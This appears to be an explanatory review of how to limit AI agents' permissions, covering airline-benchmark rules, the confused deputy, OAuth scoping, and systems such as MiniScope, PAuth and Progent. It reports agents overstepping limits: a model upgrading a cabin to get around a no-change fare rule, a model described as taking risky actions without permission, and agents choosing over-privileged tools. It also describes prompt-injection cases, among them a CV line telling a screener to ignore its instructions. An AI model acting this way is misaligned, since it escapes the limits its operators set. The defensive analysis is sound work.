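# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents: turning business rules and policy into enforceable limits

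## What an AI agent's permissions are and why they need limits

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. A language model by itself only produces text, but once a company connects it to tools, that text can trigger actions such as sending mail, changing records, moving money or running code. The agent's permissions determine which of these actions it may take, on whose behalf and under what conditions. Computer scientists have worked on permissions since the 1960s. Much of their work still applies, but they developed it for programs whose steps a programmer wrote in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it runs.

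### An airline's customer-service agent

An airline's AI agent might read bookings, change flights, cancel reservations and issue refunds while talking with a customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates such an airline to test how well language models follow a company's rules. The simulation has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of the agent's tools change the database by making or cancelling bookings, changing flights, passengers or bags, and sending travel certificates as compensation. Seven others look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human. Researchers still use this airline, and *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the same tools plus a flight-status lookup.

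A tool call is a single request from the agent to a program or service. It contains a tool name and arguments, such as "cancel reservation" and a reservation number. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four terms for the power behind such a call.

Authority is everything a person, agent or service can access or bring about. If the cancellation tool accepts any valid reservation number, the agent's authority includes cancelling any of the 2,000 reservations. A permission is narrower and covers one specific operation or access that a policy allows, such as changing the flights on an economy booking. A policy is the set of rules that determine which actions to allow, deny or send for approval. A grant is the part of a user's authority that the user hands to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. A customer who writes "move my Tuesday flight to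 Thursday if it costs less than $100" lets the agent change one booking and spend less than $100 on it. She cannot grant more than the airline lets her do herself. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive action or of a wider grant. In the simulated airline, the agent must list the details and get a "yes" before it changes a booking.

The agent's tools let it do some things that the airline's rules forbid. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool's code returns an error. But the code does not check the rules on who may change or cancel a ticket. For example, the airline forbids flight changes on basic economy, its cheapest fare, yet the tool will make them. Yao and colleagues warn of this in the written policy: "The API does not check these for the agent" (an API is the interface through which one program calls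 another). The payment rule therefore has an enforcement point, a component outside the model that every protected action must pass through and that can block the action. The fare rule exists only in the model's instructions, so it holds only as long as the model applies it correctly.

### Four principles for limiting an agent

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. For example, an agent answering a question about baggage on one booking needs to read that booking, but it does not need the cancellation tool or access to anyone else's booking.

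Reviewability means that a person can find out afterwards what the agent did and why. Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and the agent therefore refunds a ticket that is normally non-refundable. A supervisor who opens the record should find the flight-status lookup, the customer's confirmation and the call that released the money. A record of which earlier messages, data and approvals influenced an action is called provenance.

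Stoppability means that people can halt an agent mid-task and prevent its remaining actions. If an agent rebooking 200 passengers after a storm starts putting them on flights for the wrong day, the duty manager may want to stop it at passenger twelve. She needs a way to halt the agent and probably also revocation, the withdrawal of a grant or credential before it expires. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not by itself cancel a request it has already submitted, so rebookings already sent to the reservation system may still go through.

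An agent's action is reversible if people can undo it, and actions in the simulated airline vary widely in how reversible they are. A customer may add checked bags but not remove them. No tool restores a cancelled reservation, so after a mistaken cancellation the agent can only make a new booking from the remaining seats or send a certificate as an apology. Either would be a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without restoring the exact former state.

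### What computer security had already worked out

The principle of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles for systems that many people share. In the paper's first example, an airline lets a human reservation agent make and cancel reservations for people whose names he can supply. The airline may still deny him the power to print a list of reservations, so that a police request for a passenger list goes to the right level of management. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mostly as a way to limit damage. A program with few privileges can do little harm when it fails, and when someone misuses a privilege, auditors have fewer programs to examine.

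Two more of the eight principles matter for agents. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone may have changed the authority in the meantime. Fail-safe defaults require the system to allow only what someone has expressly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate and prompt a complaint, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, perhaps unnoticed. The simulated airline's cancellation tool violates both principles, since it neither checks the fare rules nor refuses by default.

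In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a kind of failure that excessive privilege can cause, using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the engineers let it write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing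 records.

Every component had worked as designed, but in Hardy's analysis the compiler held authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. Adding rules did not help, because each new clause that let programs open files created holes in secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate ones. The last time Hardy wrote the conditions down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names an object and authorises access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for her own output file, and a file name alone would no longer be enough to open a file.

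The airline's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the airline's authority over every reservation and the customer's authority over one. If a customer gives it a stranger's reservation number and asks for a cancellation, and the agent's call contains only that number, the reservation system has no way to determine whose authority the agent is using.

### Three ways an agent exceeds its limits

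The most ordinary way for an agent to break a limit is by mistake, when it misreads a booking or a rule. In 2024 the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-4o, completed about 35% of the airline tasks. It was also inconsistent on a companion set of retail tasks, where it succeeded more than 60% of the time on a single attempt but had a less than 25% chance of getting the same task right in all eight attempts. A year later *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covered 14 models on the 50 airline tasks and reported 54% for one of the newer ones, Claude Opus 4.1. These scores are now out of date, and they reflect all kinds of failure, not only broken limits. Of the 36 retail failures that Yao and colleagues examined, about a quarter came from misunderstood rules, while more than half came from wrong arguments or wrong information.

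The scores can also overstate how well an agent follows policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by making the right change without asking the customer first, and still count as successful. Some answer keys were also wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of the airline test that keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. The rest were dropped for faults that included answer keys with cancellations the airline's policy forbids.

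In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to steer it away from its user's task. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. For the airline, the hidden line might be in an email that a customer forwards. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the technology itself, which does not distinguish instructions from data. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data apart. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's warning that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in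 the same way.

The centre suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The problem is worse than with Hardy's compiler, which mixed up two authorities, because a language model can also mistake whose instructions it should follow. A designer cannot simply forbid new instructions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that an agent has to take direction from material it encounters during a task, such as the documentation of a tool it has not used before. The paper distinguishes a useful adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

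An agent can also pursue the goal it was given by means nobody authorised, even when there is no attacker and the model has misunderstood nothing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical document that Anthropic, its developer, published with the model. In it, Anthropic described the model as at times "overly agentic", taking risky actions without first asking for permission.

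A stranger case comes from τ²-bench, a later version of the airline test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a scenario in which the model, acting as a service agent, helps a distressed customer who wants to change flights on a basic economy ticket. The correct response in the test is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin first, which took the ticket out of basic economy, and then changed the flights. Anthropic called this route "insightful (and legitimate)", in a passage that dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) reproduces. In the system card, Anthropic listed the same behaviour under "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks".

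Both descriptions seem fair. The 2024 text of the airline's policy allows a cabin change on any reservation, so a check that looked at the two calls separately would pass both. Whether the agent overstepped depends on whether the airline's limit is the wording of its rule or the purpose behind it, which matters to anyone who wants to write the rule as code.

### Why access control for fixed programs does not carry over

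Access control determines which resources a program may reach and what it may do with them. Christodorescu and colleagues compare AI agents with Android apps. An Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of jobs and chooses its permissions from a list. The user sees those permissions at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. With an agent, there is no app or app developer, only a model, some tools and a sentence from the user.

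In one example, a programmer tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for tracking software work, saying that the job is done. Under least privilege, the agent may open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but may access nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the programmer gave the instruction. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change. But the agent may already have untrusted text in its working context, and someone else's instructions could shape a policy inferred from that context. Wiping the context before inferring the new policy would be safe, but it would discard everything the agent had learned.

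An agent's freedom to choose its steps also makes it hard to decide in advance what access it needs. In conventional software, the code fixes which part calls which, so a security team can list the required access beforehand. Zhou and Zhang note that different routes to the same goal can need different authority, and that permission for one route need not cover another. For example, an agent can move an airline customer to a later flight by changing the booking, which requires permission to alter that one booking. It can also cancel the booking and buy a new ticket, which requires permission to cancel, refund and charge. If a team grants exactly what the second plan requires, the agent still has more authority than the task needs.

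A person or program must also translate the user's sentence into rules that a machine can apply. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a person who must restate protection needs in "a radically different specification language" will make errors, though they had in mind human users protecting files.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

Governments have begun to publish guidance on AI agents. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

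The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. In one of their scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. Read strictly, the advice would let the airline's agent look up flight times but not handle refunds. However, the agencies also recommend phased deployment with gradually wider access, and they ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

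They also want the system to check permission at each invocation, rather than once at start-up. This is the fifty-year-old principle of complete mediation. In their scenario, which resembles the airline case, a customer-support agent relies on stored authorisation decisions. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent and uses the stale decisions to reach account functions, then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

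The agencies leave it to system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. If an agent could decide whether a $2,000 refund counts as sensitive, it would be setting its own limits.

The guidance is based on the agencies' judgement and invented scenarios, and it includes no measurements of how well any control works. A single recommendation covers live monitoring and interruption, mandatory approval, auditing and reversibility, but the agencies do not say which control to prioritise when an organisation cannot afford them all or when one interferes with another.

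There are five main views on how to enforce limits on an AI agent's permissions. The first is to restrict the agent's credentials, since an agent with no key to the refund system cannot issue a refund, whatever text its model produces. The second is to have an enforcement point check every tool call against fixed rules, which give the same answer each time and which people can inspect beforehand. The third is to use a model judge, a language model that reads a proposed action and its context and decides whether the action complies with a written policy. Its supporters argue that many rules make sense only in context. The fourth is to have a person approve the consequential actions and to keep a record so that people can review the rest. The fifth is to rely mainly on stopping agents and undoing their work, because its supporters expect every advance check to fail sometimes.

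Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether policy translation, which turns a rule written in ordinary language into a form a machine can check, can preserve the meaning of business rules. The second is whether it can do so for legal rules, whose terms often depend on how a court reads them. The third is whether the checks cover everything an agent causes, and how many false denials, or legitimate actions blocked by mistake, result.

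## The case for limiting what the agent's credentials allow

A credential, such as a password, key or temporary token, shows a service that a program is allowed to use it. Services checked credentials long before there were AI agents, and they refuse requests without the right one. The case for limiting an agent's credentials starts from that fact. Noyan makes the strongest version of the argument in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, saying that no agent can misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however it reasons and however good it is at evasion.

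Microsoft makes a more practical case. Its guidance warns against relying on prompts, or on the assurance that "the agent will only do X", instead of hard authorisation boundaries. Microsoft is concerned about prompt injection, but also about jobs that slowly outgrow their original purpose. For example, a team might give an agent a broad "Reader" role because at first it only needs to read. When the agent is later expected to fix the problems it finds, the team grants it wider access than intended.

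The services need few changes, but whoever issues the credentials has the hard job of deciding which ones each task requires.

### An identity for the agent

The easiest way to connect an agent is to give it the user's token, which Red Hat calls impersonation. The agent can then reach everything the user can, and if it calls other agents, the logs show a single identity for all of them. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity and is explicitly given only some of the user's rights.

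In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, describes how he would choose the identity an agent runs under. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business as a whole, so it runs under its own identity. It may read the queue but change only routing and labels. An agent that alters cloud infrastructure usually works for one engineer, so each request carries the engineer's identity as well as its own, and the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Any change it proposes goes through the same review as a human's.

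Red Hat's demonstration system is stricter. It denies any agent request not made on behalf of a user, so Thakker's ticket-sorting agent could not work there under its own identity alone.

Microsoft recommends giving an agent a stable identity with a named human owner and a written purpose, and putting time limits on its permissions instead of creating a new identity for each task. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, from Amazon Web Services, makes finer distinctions, separating the agent, the service account it runs under, the individual call and the user. It recommends setting broad limits on the service account and limits for one operation on the call, and having the resource check what the user may do.

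### The overlap between the user's rights and the agent's

Red Hat computes an agent's effective permissions as the intersection of what the user may access and what the agent may access. In its example, Bob belongs to Finance and Admin. He delegates to an agent called summarizer-tech, which may handle Finance and Engineering documents.

| Document | Bob alone | Agent's own scope | Bob through the agent |
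|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 Financial Report (Finance) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admin Policies (Admin) | Yes | No | No |
| Engineering Roadmap (Engineering) | No | Yes | No |
| HR Guidelines (HR) | No | No | No |
| All-Hands Summary (public) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bob can open three of the five documents himself but only two through the agent. The engineering row matters most for the confused deputy problem. The agent has access to engineering documents and Bob does not, but he cannot use the agent's access to read the roadmap because both his authority and the agent's are checked. Hardy's compiler lacked this check.

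The intersection limits the agent's access, but it may still allow far more than a task needs. If Bob wants a summary of one financial report, the agent can also read every other document that Finance is allowed to see.

### Tokens that expire and tokens that only narrow

AWS advises giving an agent temporary credentials for each task, valid for 15 to 60 minutes and restricted to the permissions the task requires. It also recommends a permission boundary, which caps the agent's permissions even if someone later changes its policy. Without one, an agent that can edit access policies could raise its own privileges. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's everyday role minimal and adding higher privileges only while a workflow needs them.

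Short lifetimes mainly limit the damage from a stolen token. Thakker advises checking what is stored alongside the token, because a refresh token can obtain new ones and is therefore effectively a long-lived secret. He prefers to combine short-lived tokens with a proxy that adds the credential to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees it. But a proxy that adds credentials to every request becomes a confused deputy itself.

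Even fifteen minutes is a long time for software that can make several calls a minute. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes least privilege at the moment of a call from least privilege over the whole life of a permission. An agent may have been entitled to every call it made and still hold access it finished using ten minutes ago.

Services often limit an agent's credentials through OAuth, the standard that lets an application act on a user's account without learning the password. The user approves one or more scopes, which are predefined permissions such as reading a calendar, and the service issues a token limited to those scopes.

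The first, RFC 8693, covers token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. Red Hat uses its pattern to record delegation. Each new token identifies the agent now acting, with the identity of whoever delegated to it nested inside. Suppose Alice, who belongs to Engineering and Finance, delegates to an agent called summarizer-tech, which asks a second agent, reviewer-ops, for another opinion. Reviewer-ops may handle Engineering and Admin. The token then identifies all three, and Red Hat's policy engine allows only the access they share, which is Engineering.

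The second extension, RFC 9396, defines rich authorisation requests, which can carry details such as an amount or a payee. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond OAuth* that an ordinary scope can permit transfers but cannot permit only a transfer of $100 to Bob. RFC 9396 can express that limit, but only if the values are known when the user approves the request. "A quarter of my Citi balance" has no fixed value until Citi reports the balance. In a long task, each call would also need its own approval, and Sharma and colleagues expect users to switch on automatic approval in response.

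When agents hand work to sub-agents, designers can use tokens whose permissions holders can narrow but never widen. One kind, the macaroon, carries a list of conditions such as "amount at most $100", and the service accepts the token only if every condition is met. Zhou and Zhang note that the cryptography prevents later delegation from expanding the permissions, though a language model may still have chosen the original scope badly.

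*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output, so a hidden instruction in a source file can't raise it. When the main agent delegates, it proposes how much authority the sub-agent should have, and that authority must fall within that limit. The drawback of setting the limit this early is that CapScope has to predict what the task needs before the agent has seen the code.

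### Five levels at which privilege can be cut

A system can reduce an agent's privilege at five levels. The airline's agent can illustrate each of them:

- **Tools visible.** For a question about baggage, the system leaves the cancellation tool off the list that the model sees.
- **The call.** The system refuses a cancellation request even if the model manages to produce one.
- **The arguments.** The agent may change a flight, but only on this customer's booking and for less than $100.
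- **The data returned.** The system removes payment details from the booking record before the model reads it.
- **Delegation.** A sub-agent that searches for flights receives no right to book them.

If a team restricts an agent at only one level, the agent may be able to get around the restriction. Hiding the cancellation tool does little to prevent cancellations if the agent can also run code and reach the reservation system directly. Likewise, if a system reduces "send this summary to Alice" to a credential for sending mail, the mail service has no basis for blocking messages to anyone else.

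### Who can know what a task needs

An administrator can guess which permissions an agent needs or base them on what the agent did before. AWS recommends starting with no permissions and offers a tool that generates a policy from logged use. But logs record what an agent used, which may be more than it needed. If the agent routinely read a whole folder to find one file, the generated policy would still allow access to the whole folder. An administrator also can't use logs to set permissions for a task that nobody has tried.

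*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sits between the agent and services such as Gmail or Slack. The agent submits the tool calls it plans to make, and the system calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. If the user has not yet granted those scopes, the system prompts the user to allow them once, for the session or always. It keeps the user's real credentials, gives the agent only a session token, and checks each call against the granted scopes before forwarding it.

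Finding the smallest set of scopes takes some work because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods (the individual operations a program can request) are available through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than necessary. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Let x(v) be 1 if the system selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and let cost(v) be the number of methods that scope v opens. The solver minimises the sum of cost(v) · x(v), on the condition that each call in the plan has at least one selected scope that covers it.

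This calculation added 1–6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues compared it with asking a language model to pick the scopes, which cost about $0.063 per request on tasks that spanned several applications. Commercial models matched the solver's optimum 70–83% of the time, and open-source models 20–34%. The models date from 2025, and the comparison favours MiniScope because its own cost function defines the optimum. The models' usual mistake was to allow too much access. Their choices opened 1.03 to 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's, depending on the test setting.

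Counting methods is a crude way to measure power. It rates a scope that allows one method for deleting mail as less powerful than a scope that allows ten for reading it. Zhu and colleagues point out that, in the calendar hierarchy, the scope for reading events ranks below the scope for reading only public events because it allows fewer methods. A solver that counts methods would therefore choose the scope for reading events, although its name suggests that it reaches more of the user's data. They allow for other cost functions and leave the choice to later work.

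MiniScope also depends on the user's attention. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains a line telling the agent to delete it afterwards. The agent's revised plan needs permission to send and to delete, so MiniScope asks for both, and the user refuses. But she was expecting a request to send mail, so she is protected only if she notices the word "delete". In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. Once a user has granted permission to send, MiniScope does not stop a hijacked agent from sending a different message to someone else.

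Sharma and colleagues concentrate on that last gap. Their system, PAuth, derives permission from the user's sentence, down to the arguments of each call. Suppose a user writes that if her Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from her Chase account. She signs the text, and both banks receive it. At Chase, a language model translates the sentence into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary code then extracts the one transfer Chase should expect, along with its conditions, from that program.

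The agent asks Citi for the balance, and Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record that the agent cannot alter. When the transfer request arrives, Chase verifies the signature, checks that the balance is more than $1,000, calculates a quarter of it and allows a $300 payment to Citi. If the agent tries to send $301, or to send $300 to John, Chase asks the user. An organisation's own spending cap would not catch such payments, because a $500 limit per payment lets an agent pay $499 when its user said $100.

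Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls constructed to depart from those tasks, for example by changing a recipient. PAuth stopped each of the 634 calls to ask the user. In their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question. One of the other 29 was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack, without saying which. All 100 ran without a question after the researchers reworded them to leave nothing open. For people who write to an agent as they would to a colleague, 71% is probably the better guide, though it is still a benchmark result.

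PAuth also requires every participating server to have a language model, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in the tests. Each server can read the user's request. If the model mistranslates the request, the user will probably get an unnecessary question, because PAuth permits nothing by default.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) addresses which tools an agent has. It describes two opposite failures: excessive agency, when an agent keeps permissions it does not need, and insufficient agency, when it fails to use a tool that the task requires. AgenTRIM does part of its work before deployment. While the agent runs, the system restricts which tools it can see at each step, so the list can change as the task does. Cutting permissions can cause the second failure. An agent without the cancellation tool cannot make wrongful cancellations, but it also cannot help a customer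 who wants to cancel.

### The need depends on the plan

MiniScope finds the least privilege for one plan, but another plan may need less, as with the two ways of moving a passenger to a later flight. Zhou and Zhang use the example of an agent that must prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It could process the records on the company's own machines, or it could fetch a broader set of data and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose both reports would be good enough. Every permission in the second plan may be essential to that plan, so a perfect optimiser would approve them all, even though the agent could have produced the report without sending data to an outside service.

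Zhou and Zhang therefore apply the test to plans. A plan π that reaches the goal at the required quality is acceptable if A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the current grant provides. If the grant covers reading the approved records and sending the report to its recipient, only the local plan passes. If no plan passes, the agent can ask for a specific addition to the grant, offer a more modest result or seek clarification.

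Sometimes no plan is clearly the least intrusive. The local plan, for example, might need access to sensitive files that the hosted service would never receive. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting the acceptable plans with their trade-offs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises the same difficulty for sets of permissions, since two sets can both be minimal while neither contains the other. It notes that MiniScope picks an optimum without any discussion of whether there is only one.

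An agent may also need to explore before it can plan. Zhou and Zhang propose first granting it limited permission to explore, then treating any further permissions the chosen plan requires as a separate request.

Left alone, many agents choose tools with more privilege than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents on 544 scenarios, in which 6 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time although a weaker one would have been enough. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) summarises results from the ToolPrivBench benchmark showing that models choose stronger tools more often after a temporary failure. These findings support using credentials that rule out the stronger tool. They also mean that a system that grants whatever the agent's plan requires will often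 grant too much.

### How over-permissioned deployed agents are

The best direct measurement of excess permissions covers only nine connectors, the links through which ChatGPT and Claude reach outside services. Zhu and colleagues compared the methods that each connector's permissions allowed with the methods allowed by the smallest permissions that would support its advertised actions. Six of the nine connectors had broader permissions than they needed.

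| Connector | Methods allowed | Methods under minimal permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised read-only functions but requested permissions that allowed changes and deletions. The extra access in Claude's Google Drive connector was optional. These findings date from late 2025 and cover only two consumer products. They describe what the connectors could have done and are not evidence that anything went wrong.

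The software frameworks developers use to build agents seem to encourage the same pattern. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several of them and found that, by default, they let developers control which tools an agent had but did not check whether each call was authorised. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agent products, 9 of 35 participants reported putting access control on the data and tools their agents could use. The other 26 may have had protections they did not mention.

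Microsoft and AWS both describe over-broad roles as a common problem, but they give no figures. Both also sell products for managing access, so there is reason to be cautious about their claims, as there is with surveys by security vendors. Noyan says that agents built by companies for internal use typically have a fixed set of credentials that covers every task the role might involve. It is hard to check from outside whether this is true of most companies.

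### When every credential is valid

Thakker concedes that neither short-lived tokens nor proxies stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. He imagines a support agent that reads a ticket with hidden instructions and, over the following week, leaks other customers' records a few at a time in its replies to the attacker. The agent is reading data it always reads and answering a ticket, as it is supposed to.

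Permissions that look low-risk when a team reviews each one alone can also combine to let an agent take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, extends the point to groups of agents. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve another agent's access. He proposes mapping which agents can influence each other, through a shared file or a direct message, and reviewing their permissions together. The map shows where influence is possible, not whether it occurs, so he offers it as an addition to ordinary access control.

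The hardest case for narrowing tokens is a limit that several sub-agents share. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, allowing each to buy one. Neither sub-agent has more authority than its parent, both tokens are valid, and each sub-agent keeps to its limit, but together they buy two items. A token can prevent a sub-agent from receiving more authority than its parent has, but it cannot by itself add up what several sub-agents have done.

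Zhou and Zhang keep a shared record of how much of the limit remains. Before buying, a sub-agent must reserve part of it, and the system checks the remaining quantity and subtracts the reservation in one indivisible step. When the first sub-agent reserves the only item, the record drops from one to zero, so the second cannot reserve anything. If checking and subtracting were separate steps, both sub-agents could read "one" before either had reduced it, and both would buy. The parent could also safely give the whole allowance to one sub-agent, but the other could then buy nothing, even if it were the one that found the item.

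The same method works for money. Thakker says the most expensive agent incident he has seen this year involved agents on one engineer's account, which spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in roughly 36 hours. He does not explain how their limits were set, but a cap on each session would not have limited the total if the agents could keep opening new sessions.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. Retries are one reason these limits are difficult. If a purchase request times out, the shop may or may not have completed it. Conventional software repeats the request with the same identifier, so the shop can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead make a new plan, perhaps splitting the order or using another tool, so that its second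 attempt no longer matches the first. Withdrawing the agent's credential would block the second attempt but wouldn't show whether the first went through. Zhou and Zhang would keep the reservation in place until the shop confirms the outcome, because the agent may already have bought the item.

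## The case for checking every action against fixed rules

An agent with valid credentials can still send the wrong email or pay the wrong person. Supporters of fixed rules therefore propose an enforcement point that checks every tool call against a written policy before the call runs. Ordinary code does the check, so the result does not depend on the model's reasoning for proposing the call.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues for checking every action by analogy with operating systems. An operating system checks what a program requests because the program could be malicious or have bugs. The paper proposes treating the model as an untrusted component in the same way, because persistent attackers have repeatedly got past defences built into models. The argument also applies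 to agents that nobody has attacked, since a check on the refund tool works the same way whether the agent misread the rules, followed a hidden instruction or decided on its own that a refund would please the customer.

People can read fixed rules and explain a refusal by pointing to the relevant line, and software can analyse the rules before deployment. If a team removes a permission from a policy, everything the policy blocked before stays blocked, whereas retraining a model to refuse one more thing could make it allow something it used to refuse.

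Rules are hard to write for a task nobody has seen yet. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out that a policy loose enough for every task lets attacks through, while one written for a single task is too narrow for any other. Their system, Progent, starts with a small policy for each task and changes it as the agent works.

### How Progent builds a policy during a task

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, such as a payment below a given amount or a recipient on a given list. Forbidding rules take effect before allowing ones, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. The agent then receives an error message with the reason, so it can try another way to finish the task.

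A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent reads anything from outside. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week".

| Step | What the agent does | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the request | Allows only a search for that email |
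| 1 | Finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent mail on the user's Slack | Proposes new permissions to read mail, look up Slack details and send Slack messages, and waits for approval |
| 2 | Looks up the user's Slack handle, "alice" | Restricts Slack messages to alice, without asking |
| 3 | Reads 20 emails, one with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | Leaves the policy as it was |
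| 4 | Tries to forward the inbox | Blocks the call, since no rule allows sending email |
| 5 | Posts the summary to alice on Slack | Allows the call |

The legitimate request for new permissions at step 1 and the hidden instruction at step 3 both arrived by email. Progent checks whether a proposed policy would let the agent do anything new and, if so, requires approval, rather than trying to tell these messages apart by their wording.

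Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. An updated policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), even if nothing changes. It is an expansion if it allows at least one call that P does not. Progent compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. It finds none at step 2 because the old policy already allowed the agent to message anyone, including alice.

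At step 3, the model that drafts the updates may recognise the hidden instruction and propose no change. If the model is fooled, it may propose a rule that allows sending email. The solver will classify that rule as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. Between approvals, the set of calls the agent can make can therefore only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

Before the model drafts a policy update, Progent prompts it separately to judge whether the latest tool call is likely to require one. That prompt leaves out the tool's output, so an attacker's text cannot influence the answer. An organisation can also write permanent rules that override the drafted policy. For example, an airline could forbid refunds to any card not on the customer's profile, and no update made during a task could lift that ban.

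### What the attack benchmarks measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that does banking, handles Slack messages, books travel and manages email, calendars and files. In the attacked runs, a tool returns data containing a prompt injection. Researchers measure how often the agent finishes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's. Agent Security Bench (ASB) tests similar attacks on ten kinds of agent, using five templates for the attacker's wording.

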